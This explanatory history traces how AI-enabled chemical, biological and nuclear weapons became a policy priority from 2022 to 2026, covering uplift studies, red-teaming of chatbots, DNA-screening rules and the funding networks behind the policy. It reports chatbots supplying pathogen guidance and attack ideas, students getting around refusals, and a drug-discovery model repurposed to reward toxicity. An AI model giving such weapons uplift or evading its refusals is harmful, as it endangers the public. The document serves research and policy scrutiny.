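# How AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear weapons became a policy priority, 2022–2026

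## What counts as an AI-enabled weapon of mass destruction, and who makes the policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can explain technical subjects, write software and predict how molecules will behave. From 2022, governments began to worry that these abilities might help someone obtain a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. By 2026 that worry had shaped executive orders, international summits, government testing programmes, state laws and the rules for buying synthetic DNA. There was little evidence of this risk when the first measures appeared, and specialists have disputed that evidence ever since. Some measures lapsed within two years and others came back in a new form. From 2025, officials divided their attention between these weapons and two other risks, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems.

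No treaty defines an "AI-enabled" weapon of mass destruction. In policy documents, the phrase means a familiar kind of weapon that a person, group or state obtains, or makes more destructive, with help from an AI system. The weapon need not contain any AI. The phrase also implies intent. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* observed that assessments of AI and biology have dealt largely with deliberate misuse (biosecurity) and argued for more attention to laboratory accidents (biosafety).

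### The basic terms

Governments group these weapons under the acronym CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Sarin is a chemical weapon, weaponised anthrax is biological, a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives is radiological, and the Hiroshima bomb was nuclear. The four have little in common technically. A chemical weapon poisons the people it reaches, often within minutes. A biological weapon causes disease, sometimes after days or weeks, and some pathogens spread far beyond the people first exposed. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which an AI chatbot cannot supply.

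The nuclear part of this policy therefore concerns proliferation, specifically whether a state or group could learn from a model something about nuclear weapons that it could not readily learn elsewhere. Whether armed forces should use AI in early warning or launch decisions is a separate question of military command, addressed through separate diplomacy.

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. Testers usually estimate it with a harmless stand-in task. They might ask two groups of students to plan a routine laboratory procedure and give a chatbot to only one group. If 30 per cent succeed with the chatbot and 20 per cent without it, the uplift on that task is ten percentage points.

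Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as internet search, already allow. A chatbot that recites a page from a library textbook may teach its user a lot, but its marginal risk is almost zero because the textbook was already available. In 2023, a one-hour exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had students without scientific training question chatbots about pandemic pathogens, and the answers alarmed many readers. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, pointed out that no second group had looked for the same information on the internet. Without that comparison, the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added.

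Good measurements take time. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that participants in a June 2025 round table of more than 50 experts attributed this to uneven biological data and to tacit knowledge, the laboratory know-how that people acquire by practice and seldom write down. One participant remarked that the research then shaping policy dated from 2024 and had used models from 2022. Lawmakers who consult an uplift study may therefore be reading about a model much weaker than the ones available.

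A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but had long stopped being one by 2026. Because the most capable models keep changing, laws usually define frontier models by training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model), the developer's revenue, or both.

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2 (2023), is one whose trained parameters, or weights, outsiders can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and, as Sandbrink warned, users can remove its safeguards.

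A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, rather than ordinary text. One example is Evo 2, which learned from genomes. It can predict the effects of genetic variation and support design at the scale of a genome, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's joint safety body. Other authors use the terms "biological design tool" or "biological foundation model", which differ slightly in what they cover. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the subject, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

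### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Policy documents often don't distinguish between two concerns. General chatbots might give more people access to knowledge that specialists already have, and biological AI models might expand what specialists can design. Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, set out this distinction in 2023, and both the Federation of American Scientists' round table and the Frontier Model Forum later organised their findings around it.

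The argument about access starts with how a chatbot differs from a search engine. A chatbot can combine scattered sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise points the beginner would not have known to ask about. Sandbrink expected later systems to help with laboratory troubleshooting too. The main doubt concerns tacit knowledge, which he divided into kinds. A chatbot can do little to give a novice manual skills such as pipetting. But experts also make small adjustments that they never write down but could explain if asked, and a good assistant might learn to supply those. Much of the later argument over uplift is about how much this second kind of help would enable a novice to do, because fluent answers alone do not produce laboratory results.

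The argument about the ceiling concerns states and well-equipped groups, which stand to gain most from design models because the models still demand skill. Sandbrink noted that the United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. If design tools made such weapons more predictable, governments might be less reluctant to plan for their use. He also feared that the tools could eventually enable pathogens worse than any in nature. If both kinds of AI advanced together, he reasoned, the ceiling would rise and more people would be able to reach it. He called all of this "still largely speculative" when he wrote.

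The distinction matters because each worry calls for rules aimed at different people. A handful of companies build the leading chatbots, and a government can ask them to test each model before release, make it refuse certain requests and watch for suspicious accounts. Universities and firms of many sizes build biological models. In 2023, Sandbrink noted, they often published these models openly, which leaves no operator able to monitor the users. A rule written for chatbot companies can therefore miss biological models altogether. Participants at the 2025 round table thought this combination fitted badly with weapons control's habit of applying the same approach to every case. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA have appealed to people with either worry, because a design has to become physical material whichever kind of AI helped produce it.

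By 2026 the two worries, wider access and a higher ceiling, had begun to overlap. The Frontier Model Forum described how AI agents, which plan a task and use software tools with little supervision, might select and run biological models for people who lack the expertise. A general-purpose product would then widen access to the higher ceiling. The evidence so far is modest. In evaluations the Forum cited, agents managed the initial steps of choosing and operating such tools, and the Forum expected them to coordinate whole workflows in the near future.

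### The position before 2022

Law on these weapons and policy on AI had little to do with each other before 2022. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban the weapons outright. Fakti.bg's *The New Danger*, a news explainer, puts membership of the biological treaty at 189 states, with Egypt, Syria and Israel outside. Only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, report that the destruction of declared stockpiles ended in the United States in July 2023. Both treaties are agreements among states, whereas fears about chatbots have mostly concerned individuals and small groups. The main American safeguard against misuse by such people was guidance issued by the US health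 department on 12 October 2010, which asked sellers of made-to-order DNA to check both the customer and the sequence. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first national guidance of its kind. Most firms seem to have followed it, but Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, stress that it stayed voluntary even for scientists with federal grants. As late as February 2023, according to *Safety by design*, no government required such checks.

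AI policy in those years dealt mainly with bias, privacy and competition. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 classed systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing as high-risk, while American regulators were suing Google and Facebook over their market power. The separation still had effects in 2025, when experts at the Federation of American Scientists round table complained that responsibility for AI and biology was scattered across agencies, jurisdictions and private companies.

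### Who makes the policy

Congress can bind everyone in the United States, including private laboratories, but it moves slowly. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026, and the bill was still pending in mid-November. It would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA sellers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

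The White House acts faster, through executive orders and conditions on research grants, but a later president can undo its work. In May 2025, for example, a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace screening rules that were barely a year old, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Grant conditions also apply only to those who receive federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes the replacement policy for not covering privately funded buyers. State legislatures, especially California's, have meanwhile written laws on frontier models, while Congress has not.

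The British government held the first international summit on AI safety and built one of the earliest state programmes for testing models. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by up to £300 million of public funding and company commitments, to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

The testing institutes are government bodies that examine advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release and by agreement with the developer. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

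OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and their rivals build the frontier models, do much of the testing and lobby over the rules. They have sometimes asked for regulation, including of other industries. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory DNA screening, which DNA sellers would have to carry out. DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

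Biosecurity organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, research institutes such as the RAND Corporation, and several university centres supply studies, expert witnesses and draft provisions. Funders already interested in catastrophic risk support part of this work, and critics have objected to this funding. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published Chaudhry and Klein's paper and funded the Federation of American Scientists report.

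### Turning points, March 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Researchers publish an experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposes toxic molecules |
| June 2023 | An MIT team publishes its classroom exercise on chatbots and pandemic pathogens |
| 25 July 2023 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns a US Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons |
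| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which includes CBRN provisions |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 29 April 2024 | The White House issues a DNA-screening framework for federally funded research |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
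| 5 May 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14292, which tells agencies to revise or replace the screening framework |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier AI law |
| 24 October 2026 | The British government announces the AI Biosecurity Lab |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues a national DNA-screening policy for recipients of federal life-sciences funding |

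## The demonstrations of 2022 and 2023 that reached policymakers

### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

The best-known early experiment on AI and weapons began as preparation for a conference talk. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on new science relevant to such weapons. In 2020 it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases, to speak about how someone might misuse AI drug-discovery software. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's scientists later wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist,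 decided to try misusing such software themselves.

The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally penalises candidates for predicted toxicity, but for the exercise the team made it reward them instead. The program ran overnight on a 2015 Mac and produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules, and the software rated many of the new ones as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina remarked that the work closely resembled an ordinary day at the company.

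He and Ekins then wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not narrow the list down or synthesise anything, so the toxicity of the new molecules was only a computer's prediction. Later descriptions tended to omit this. The statement from King's College London called all 40,000 molecules "highly toxic". In an August 2022 podcast from the national-security site Lawfare, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) introduced the model as one that could design thousands of new biochemical weapons in hours.

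Urbina and Ekins wrote up the exercise with Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it as a short commentary in March 2022. Members of the team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on it. Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development". Ekins also used the material in a slide deck for the US National Academies, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, and Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues used it in a follow-up article, *AI in drug discovery* (2023).

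Most of the commentary's recommendations concerned the conduct of scientists. It proposed ethical training for students, discussion at scientific conferences, and a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. It also suggested that developers keep their models on their own servers and let users send requests through an interface, so that developers could control who used the models and for what.

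Critics replied that a shortage of deadly molecules had never held weapons programmes back. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, ridiculed the prospect of AI inventing chemical agents "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, said that practice had repeatedly fallen far short of theory in past programmes. She thought regulation was premature until someone showed that the software could readily lead to a weapon.

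Urbina and Ekins answered that they had meant the work as a first step in drawing attention to misuse, and Ekins stressed the value of the same tools in medicine. They had partly anticipated the objection in their commentary, writing that many companies make molecules to order with "few if any checks" on toxic ones, so an attacker might be able to pay one to make them. That is a serious argument about regulation, but the team had not tested it by placing an order. The exercise established that a firm with the right software and expertise could cheaply generate a long list of suspect molecules, but not whether anyone could make them or whether they would be worse than existing weapons.

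### Expert testing of GPT-4

Urbina and Ekins were specialists using a tool made for specialists. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, attention moved to chatbots, which anyone could use, and soon to biological weapons.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published an account of the model's hazards. It had engaged outside experts in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. Some of them examined whether GPT-4 could give useful information to people seeking CBRN weapons, putting a set of questions to both the model and ordinary search engines. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours.

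OpenAI qualified this finding by noting that information is only one "ingredient" of a weapon and that the testers had assessed the model's capabilities without estimating how likely anyone was to misuse them. The company also admitted that its safeguards were limited and in some respects brittle.

Officials could read all this without a private briefing. The comparison with search engines was better than anything in the public reports of the next few months, but it was informal. Experts chose the questions and knew which tool they were using, and OpenAI did not publish the full set of questions and answers. Saving a specialist several hours may matter little in a project that takes months of laboratory work, and the result is even weaker evidence of how much the tool would help a beginner.

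### The box of test tubes

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a black box into a government building next to the White House to brief officials on AI and biological weapons. Casagrande led Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that had begun testing chatbots for their developers that February. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box was slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube and held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could, "if assembled correctly", start a pandemic. A chatbot had provided the recipe. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) identifies the building as the Eisenhower Executive Office Building and adds that the chatbot had also offered ideas about how to carry out an attack.

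The accounts disagree about which chatbot was used. Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, names Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. The article doesn't name the colleague, but the year, setting and contents fit Casagrande's briefing. The newspaper interviewed Esvelt, so its version is probably more reliable. Gryphon was testing Claude for Anthropic in the same months, which may explain why the two chatbots were confused.

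The briefing alarmed White House officials, according to *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a Bloomberg podcast episode about the same reporting. This was probably because Casagrande showed them physical materials, whereas Urbina's team had offered a list of molecules on a computer. The test tubes suggested that a person with a chatbot's instructions could acquire the parts.

The box was weak evidence of uplift, though. Esvelt engineers organisms for a living and could tell a sound answer from a bad one, so his success was a poor guide to a novice's chances. Nobody assembled the pieces, which is the stage where sceptics expect an amateur to fail. The demonstration also did not show how much Esvelt could have gathered from scientific papers alone. RAND nevertheless wrote that the box had impressed on officials "how rapidly AI had collapsed the barriers", which goes well beyond what its contents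 could establish.

### The MIT classroom exercise

Esvelt was also responsible for the MIT exercise published that June, which Sandbrink criticised for lacking a comparison group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, which took place in a course called Safeguarding the Future. Three groups of three or four students and instructors each had an hour, one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4, to find out whether these systems could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. People with graduate training in the sciences did not take part.

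Within the hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses, and discussed gaps in the screening of DNA orders. They refused to answer only occasionally, and the groups got around those refusals.

The paper describes its method as "a qualitative classroom exercise". The groups kept no detailed records, and the manuscript was based on their oral reports at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts lecture on biological risk and could use search engines on their own devices during the hour, which made it even harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

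Soice and colleagues also conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to start one. They attributed this mainly to how little scientists yet knew about which agents could cause a pandemic, and much less to the chatbots' weaknesses. They therefore argued that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". The exercise could not support that prediction, because the students spent only an hour talking with chatbots and did no laboratory work.

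Sandbrink left open whether chatbots taught such subjects any better than search engines, but he thought that ignorance had hampered some earlier groups. One hypothesis is that the lead scientist of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was trying to use, a mistake that a tutor might have corrected.

The MIT paper also proposed remedies to policymakers. Outside specialists would evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, before its public release. Developers would remove the most dangerous publications from their training data; a preliminary estimate put these at under 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. All DNA suppliers would screen their orders, and their screening would be verified. Esvelt had an interest in DNA screening because he was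 affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which provides a screening system. Outside testing and DNA screening both later entered government policy in some form, although many other people were also arguing for them.

### Anthropic's six-month study

Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* on 26 July 2023, the day after Amodei's Senate testimony. The company reported spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who tried to obtain harmful biological information from its model. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that cover the public product.

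Gryphon did much of this work, and its head gave the fullest public description of it in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI in December 2023. His team wrote several dozen questions covering the whole course of a biological weapons effort, and asked each one at least ten times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. A team member with postdoctoral experience of one dangerous virus judged that the models could solve common laboratory problems with the virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

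Gryphon also tested versions that simulated the model as it had been several months or a year before, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that his team would probably have found the risk low if it had done the study a year earlier, and might have found models that could truly aid misuse if it had done the study a year later.

Anthropic based its published warning more on this trend than on what the model could already do. It described the present effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought that serious risks might arrive within two to three years. The forecast assumed that accuracy would keep rising as models grew and gained access to tools, and that more accurate answers would be of more practical help. The study had evidence that accuracy was rising, but no laboratory evidence that this made the answers more helpful in practice.

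Anthropic also wrote that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with internet access alone, but the same post listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments still to be done. The claim therefore rested on the judgement of experts who had watched the model at work. They may well have been right, but outsiders could not check, because the company considered the details "highly sensitive" and shared them only with governments, other laboratories and selected stakeholders. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, and on safeguards that it said had substantially reduced the risk.

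### Missing comparisons and secret details

There were good reasons for the secrecy, since a transcript that proves a chatbot gives dangerous advice also contains the advice. But withholding it meant that officials had to rely on people they trusted and other scientists could not repeat the work. Anthropic declined to comment further on its findings when Semafor asked in November 2023 for its article *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). By then Vice President Kamala Harris had spoken publicly of "AI-formulated bioweapons". Semafor's reporter concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that chatbots raised the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. She also found that AI researchers who wrote about the danger rarely mentioned the practical obstacles that biosecurity scholars described to her.

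Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, one of those scholars, extended her objection from chemistry to biology. She argued that living material is fragile and that each stage of a weapons programme needs people with hands-on experience of that particular organism. Casagrande told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. Their views were largely compatible, because he had measured answers and she was talking about laboratory work.

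Casagrande acknowledged in his December statement that red-teaming alone could not determine whether the knowledge a chatbot supplied was enough to enable an attack, or whether the chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. He described an early comparison by RAND and Gryphon in which some teams planned an attack on paper with a chatbot and others with only the internet. The chatbot teams did significantly better on the operational side of their plans, but there was no significant difference on the science. Few teams took part, and Casagrande called the finding preliminary. He called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison "a major shortcoming of our work so far".

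Larger controlled studies came after the demonstrations had reached the White House and the Senate. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports one that Gryphon helped OpenAI design. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use either the internet or a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes trials with an internet-only control group.

The problem of secrecy was harder to resolve. In its 2026 investigation, The New York Times withheld the most dangerous details but showed its chatbot transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One found some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists. The chatbots' developers maintained that the conversations did not contain enough detail for anyone to cause harm.

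In October 2026, Raj Panjabi, who was the White House's top biosecurity official in 2023, listed evidence that he thinks should prompt government action (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*). One example was proof that a person without advanced training had used AI to overcome experimental problems that once required an expert's judgement. He expressly excluded an AI system answering a dangerous biological question, which is most of what the chatbot demonstrations of 2023 had shown.

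## Why biological misuse became the leading example of frontier AI risk

President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general models that could threaten security. It gave three examples of the danger: helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. In speeches and testimony, speakers often used biological weapons to represent all of these dangers. Amodei focused his opening statement to the Senate on them, and Vice President Harris raised them in a speech two days after the order. Anthropic's first safety policy also made them the "first area of effort" in its testing.

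The demonstrations can't fully explain why biological misuse became the leading example, since the best-known one of 2022 was about chemistry. *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Rosenzweig, 2022) responded to it by warning of new "catastrophic biological and chemical weapons", although the software had proposed only toxic chemicals. Other possible explanations are the argument about expertise, the memory of COVID-19, an organised group of specialists and funders, the ease of writing tests, and party politics. Participants gave some of these reasons at the time, while others are inferred from dates and circumstances.

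### Expertise as the missing ingredient

A pathogen that spreads from person to person can cause harm far out of proportion to the attacker's budget. If the main obstacle to making one is a lack of knowledge, AI that supplies the knowledge removes that obstacle. Amodei made this case under oath at a Senate hearing in July 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps keep the public safe. He said he had chosen the subject for his short remarks because it combined "imminence and severity".

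Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, later gave a fuller version of the argument in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He imagined a chatbot that could advise an attacker as well as a human expert could. He reasoned that only a small share of people have the necessary expertise, and fewer still would want to use it for an attack. The chatbot would give expert advice to anyone who wanted to carry out an attack but lacked the expertise.

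Suppose, for illustration, that in a population of 100 million, one person in a million wants to cause a pandemic and one in ten thousand has the skills. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If a chatbot gave everyone the skills, the number would be 100. The calculation fails if advice alone does not give people the skills, or if they cannot get the materials.

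Karnofsky believed that some of these weapons required no especially scarce materials, but he conceded that strict controls on DNA synthesis might stop even a well-advised attacker. More than a year after the executive order, he wrote that experiments were still under way to test whether a human expert could coach a novice remotely, and that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of the threats on his list.

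Specialists also disagreed about the premise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) described an optimistic camp, which pointed to the absence of major biological attacks in recent decades despite repeated warnings, and a pessimistic camp, which pointed to experiments in which scientists had built powerful viruses from commercially available inputs. The philosopher Alex John London objected to the vocabulary, arguing in *"Emergent Abilities," AI, and Biosecurity* that loose talk of AI systems acquiring "emergent abilities" had added avoidable uncertainty to the subject. The expertise argument is the best documented motive for the focus on biological misuse, because its advocates stated it publicly and repeatedly, but its accuracy as a forecast was much less certain.

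### COVID-19 as a yardstick

Karnofsky used the coronavirus pandemic to show what a biological weapon might cost, citing a United Nations estimate of trillions of dollars in lost output. His earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) quoted a paper that put the loss by 2024 at $13.8 trillion. CNAS wrote that COVID-19 had shown the American government could not contain a major outbreak.

The pandemic also changed who worked in government. It led to more federal research on defence against biological weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and by the end of Biden's term in January 2025 the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, though the team may have been a different size when officials first took up AI. The administration had issued a National Biodefense Strategy in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, so biological threats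 already had official attention when chatbots arrived. That attention plausibly helped make biological misuse a concern in AI policy, but the link between the strategy and AI policy is inferred from the dates.

The comparison with COVID-19 also fits only agents that spread widely, and many biological weapons would not. Anthrax, for example, does not pass readily between people. Policymakers who expect every AI-assisted biological attack to resemble COVID-19 will overestimate the danger of most of them. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, argues that Washington confuses pandemics with biological weapons.

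### Specialists, funders and fellows

Researchers who had spent years studying pandemic threats were ready to advise on AI when governments asked. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page lists thirteen policy documents from November 2023 to October 2025, most of them replies to official consultations. The centre urged governments to concentrate on AI that could help start a pandemic. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the centre, applied the same priority to testing AI models. The list is good evidence that experts helped keep biology on the agenda, but its earliest document came nine days after the executive order, so it is poor evidence that they put biology there.

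Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, ran grant programmes on both AI and biosecurity. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and pays particular attention to threats to human survival. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for training and research in technology policy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Politico reported a $10 million gift for biosecurity in May 2023, while Open Philanthropy's own record lists $14 million.

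RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend these gifts at his discretion. He had earlier founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Between CSET and RAND, he held senior White House posts on technology and security from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces how he brought a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the administration. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show how the White House hired Buchanan to work on AI policy and who paid his salary. The article links him to one policy, the restriction of computer-chip exports to China, and gives no evidence that anyone used this route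 into government to promote concern about biological misuse.

The fellowships provided another route. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for the first group. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had only limited involvement in AI policy.

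RAND staff also shaped parts of the executive order, according to the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon, whom Schreckinger (2023) interviewed in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Some of their colleagues at RAND worried that it was being used to promote effective altruist ideas. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

Documentary evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that this network had money and access, but the evidence that it caused the emphasis on biology is weaker. Open Philanthropy also funded work on AI systems escaping human control, and the critics in Politico's coverage complained mainly about that subject. People outside the foundation's circle worried about biology too. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had built a separate influence network in Washington, called AI-powered biological warfare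 the "biggest issue" in September 2022, according to a headline cited by the Belfer Center.

### Questions with checkable answers

Companies and governments needed something to measure, and in biology they could ask specialists to write questions, put them to a model and mark the answers, as Gryphon had done for Anthropic. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes tests made up of simple questions as the most common kind in 2024, and as much quicker and cheaper than laboratory trials. A model that answered badly was unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but good answers were weaker evidence that a model was dangerous.

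Ease of testing does not explain why biology came ahead of the other risks. Google tested Gemini 1.5 on biological and nuclear information with the same two methods, open-ended prompts and multiple-choice questions, and had a separate set of questions for chemistry. Cyber skills are even easier to test because whole operations take place online, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) points out. Karnofsky required each danger on his list to be testable in principle, but cyberattacks and political persuasion also met that requirement. Testability probably favored biology mainly over uncontrolled AI, a risk for which he described the science of detection as young.

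### An example for both parties

Someone can worry about terrorists using chatbots without believing that AI will ever act on its own. Washington had also worried about similar risks before. Semafor noted that Senator Dianne Feinstein had tried to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet nearly 30 years earlier.

There is some direct evidence that the issue appealed to both parties. In September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic AI risks, especially biological ones. Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

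It is plausible that biology became prominent because it appealed to both parties, but this is mostly an inference. The July hearing at which Amodei spoke is ambiguous evidence for it. Its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that "the science fiction image" of a device out of control, perhaps creating pandemic viruses, had riveted the public. He also discussed autonomous AI and insisted that the danger was already real. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, named his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. The two men had already introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies, so their alliance on AI began before Amodei's warning and had much to do with distrust of large technology firms.

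### Biology beside the other dangers

The table compares the five dangers as they appeared in 2023 and 2024. The judgements about harm and testing draw mainly on Karnofsky and CSIS, and those about politics are largely inference.

| Danger | Harm, and whether expertise is the scarce input | Precedent in public memory | Specialists and funders | Testing | Political appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
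| Biological | Possibly a pandemic; expertise thought to be the main barrier | COVID-19 | Established biosecurity centres with large philanthropic grants | Easy to question a model, hard to test real-world help | Broad; involves a human attacker |
| Chemical | Usually limited to people exposed; expertise and quantity both matter | Past attacks; the 2022 drug-discovery exercise | Treaty inspectors and state laboratories | Similar to biology | Broad; involves a human attacker |
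| Nuclear | Enormous, but weapons material is scarce | Hiroshima and the Cold War | Government weapons laboratories | Questions are possible, but some answers are classified | Broad; involves a state or group |
| Cyber | Billions of dollars; AI may supply expertise to attackers and defenders | NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack | Large security industry and government agencies | Easiest, since the work is digital | Broad; involves a human attacker |
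| Autonomy (loss of control) | Possibly extreme; depends on the AI system's own behaviour | No comparable event by 2023 | Many of the same funders as biology | Difficult; methods were new | Divisive; critics called it science fiction |

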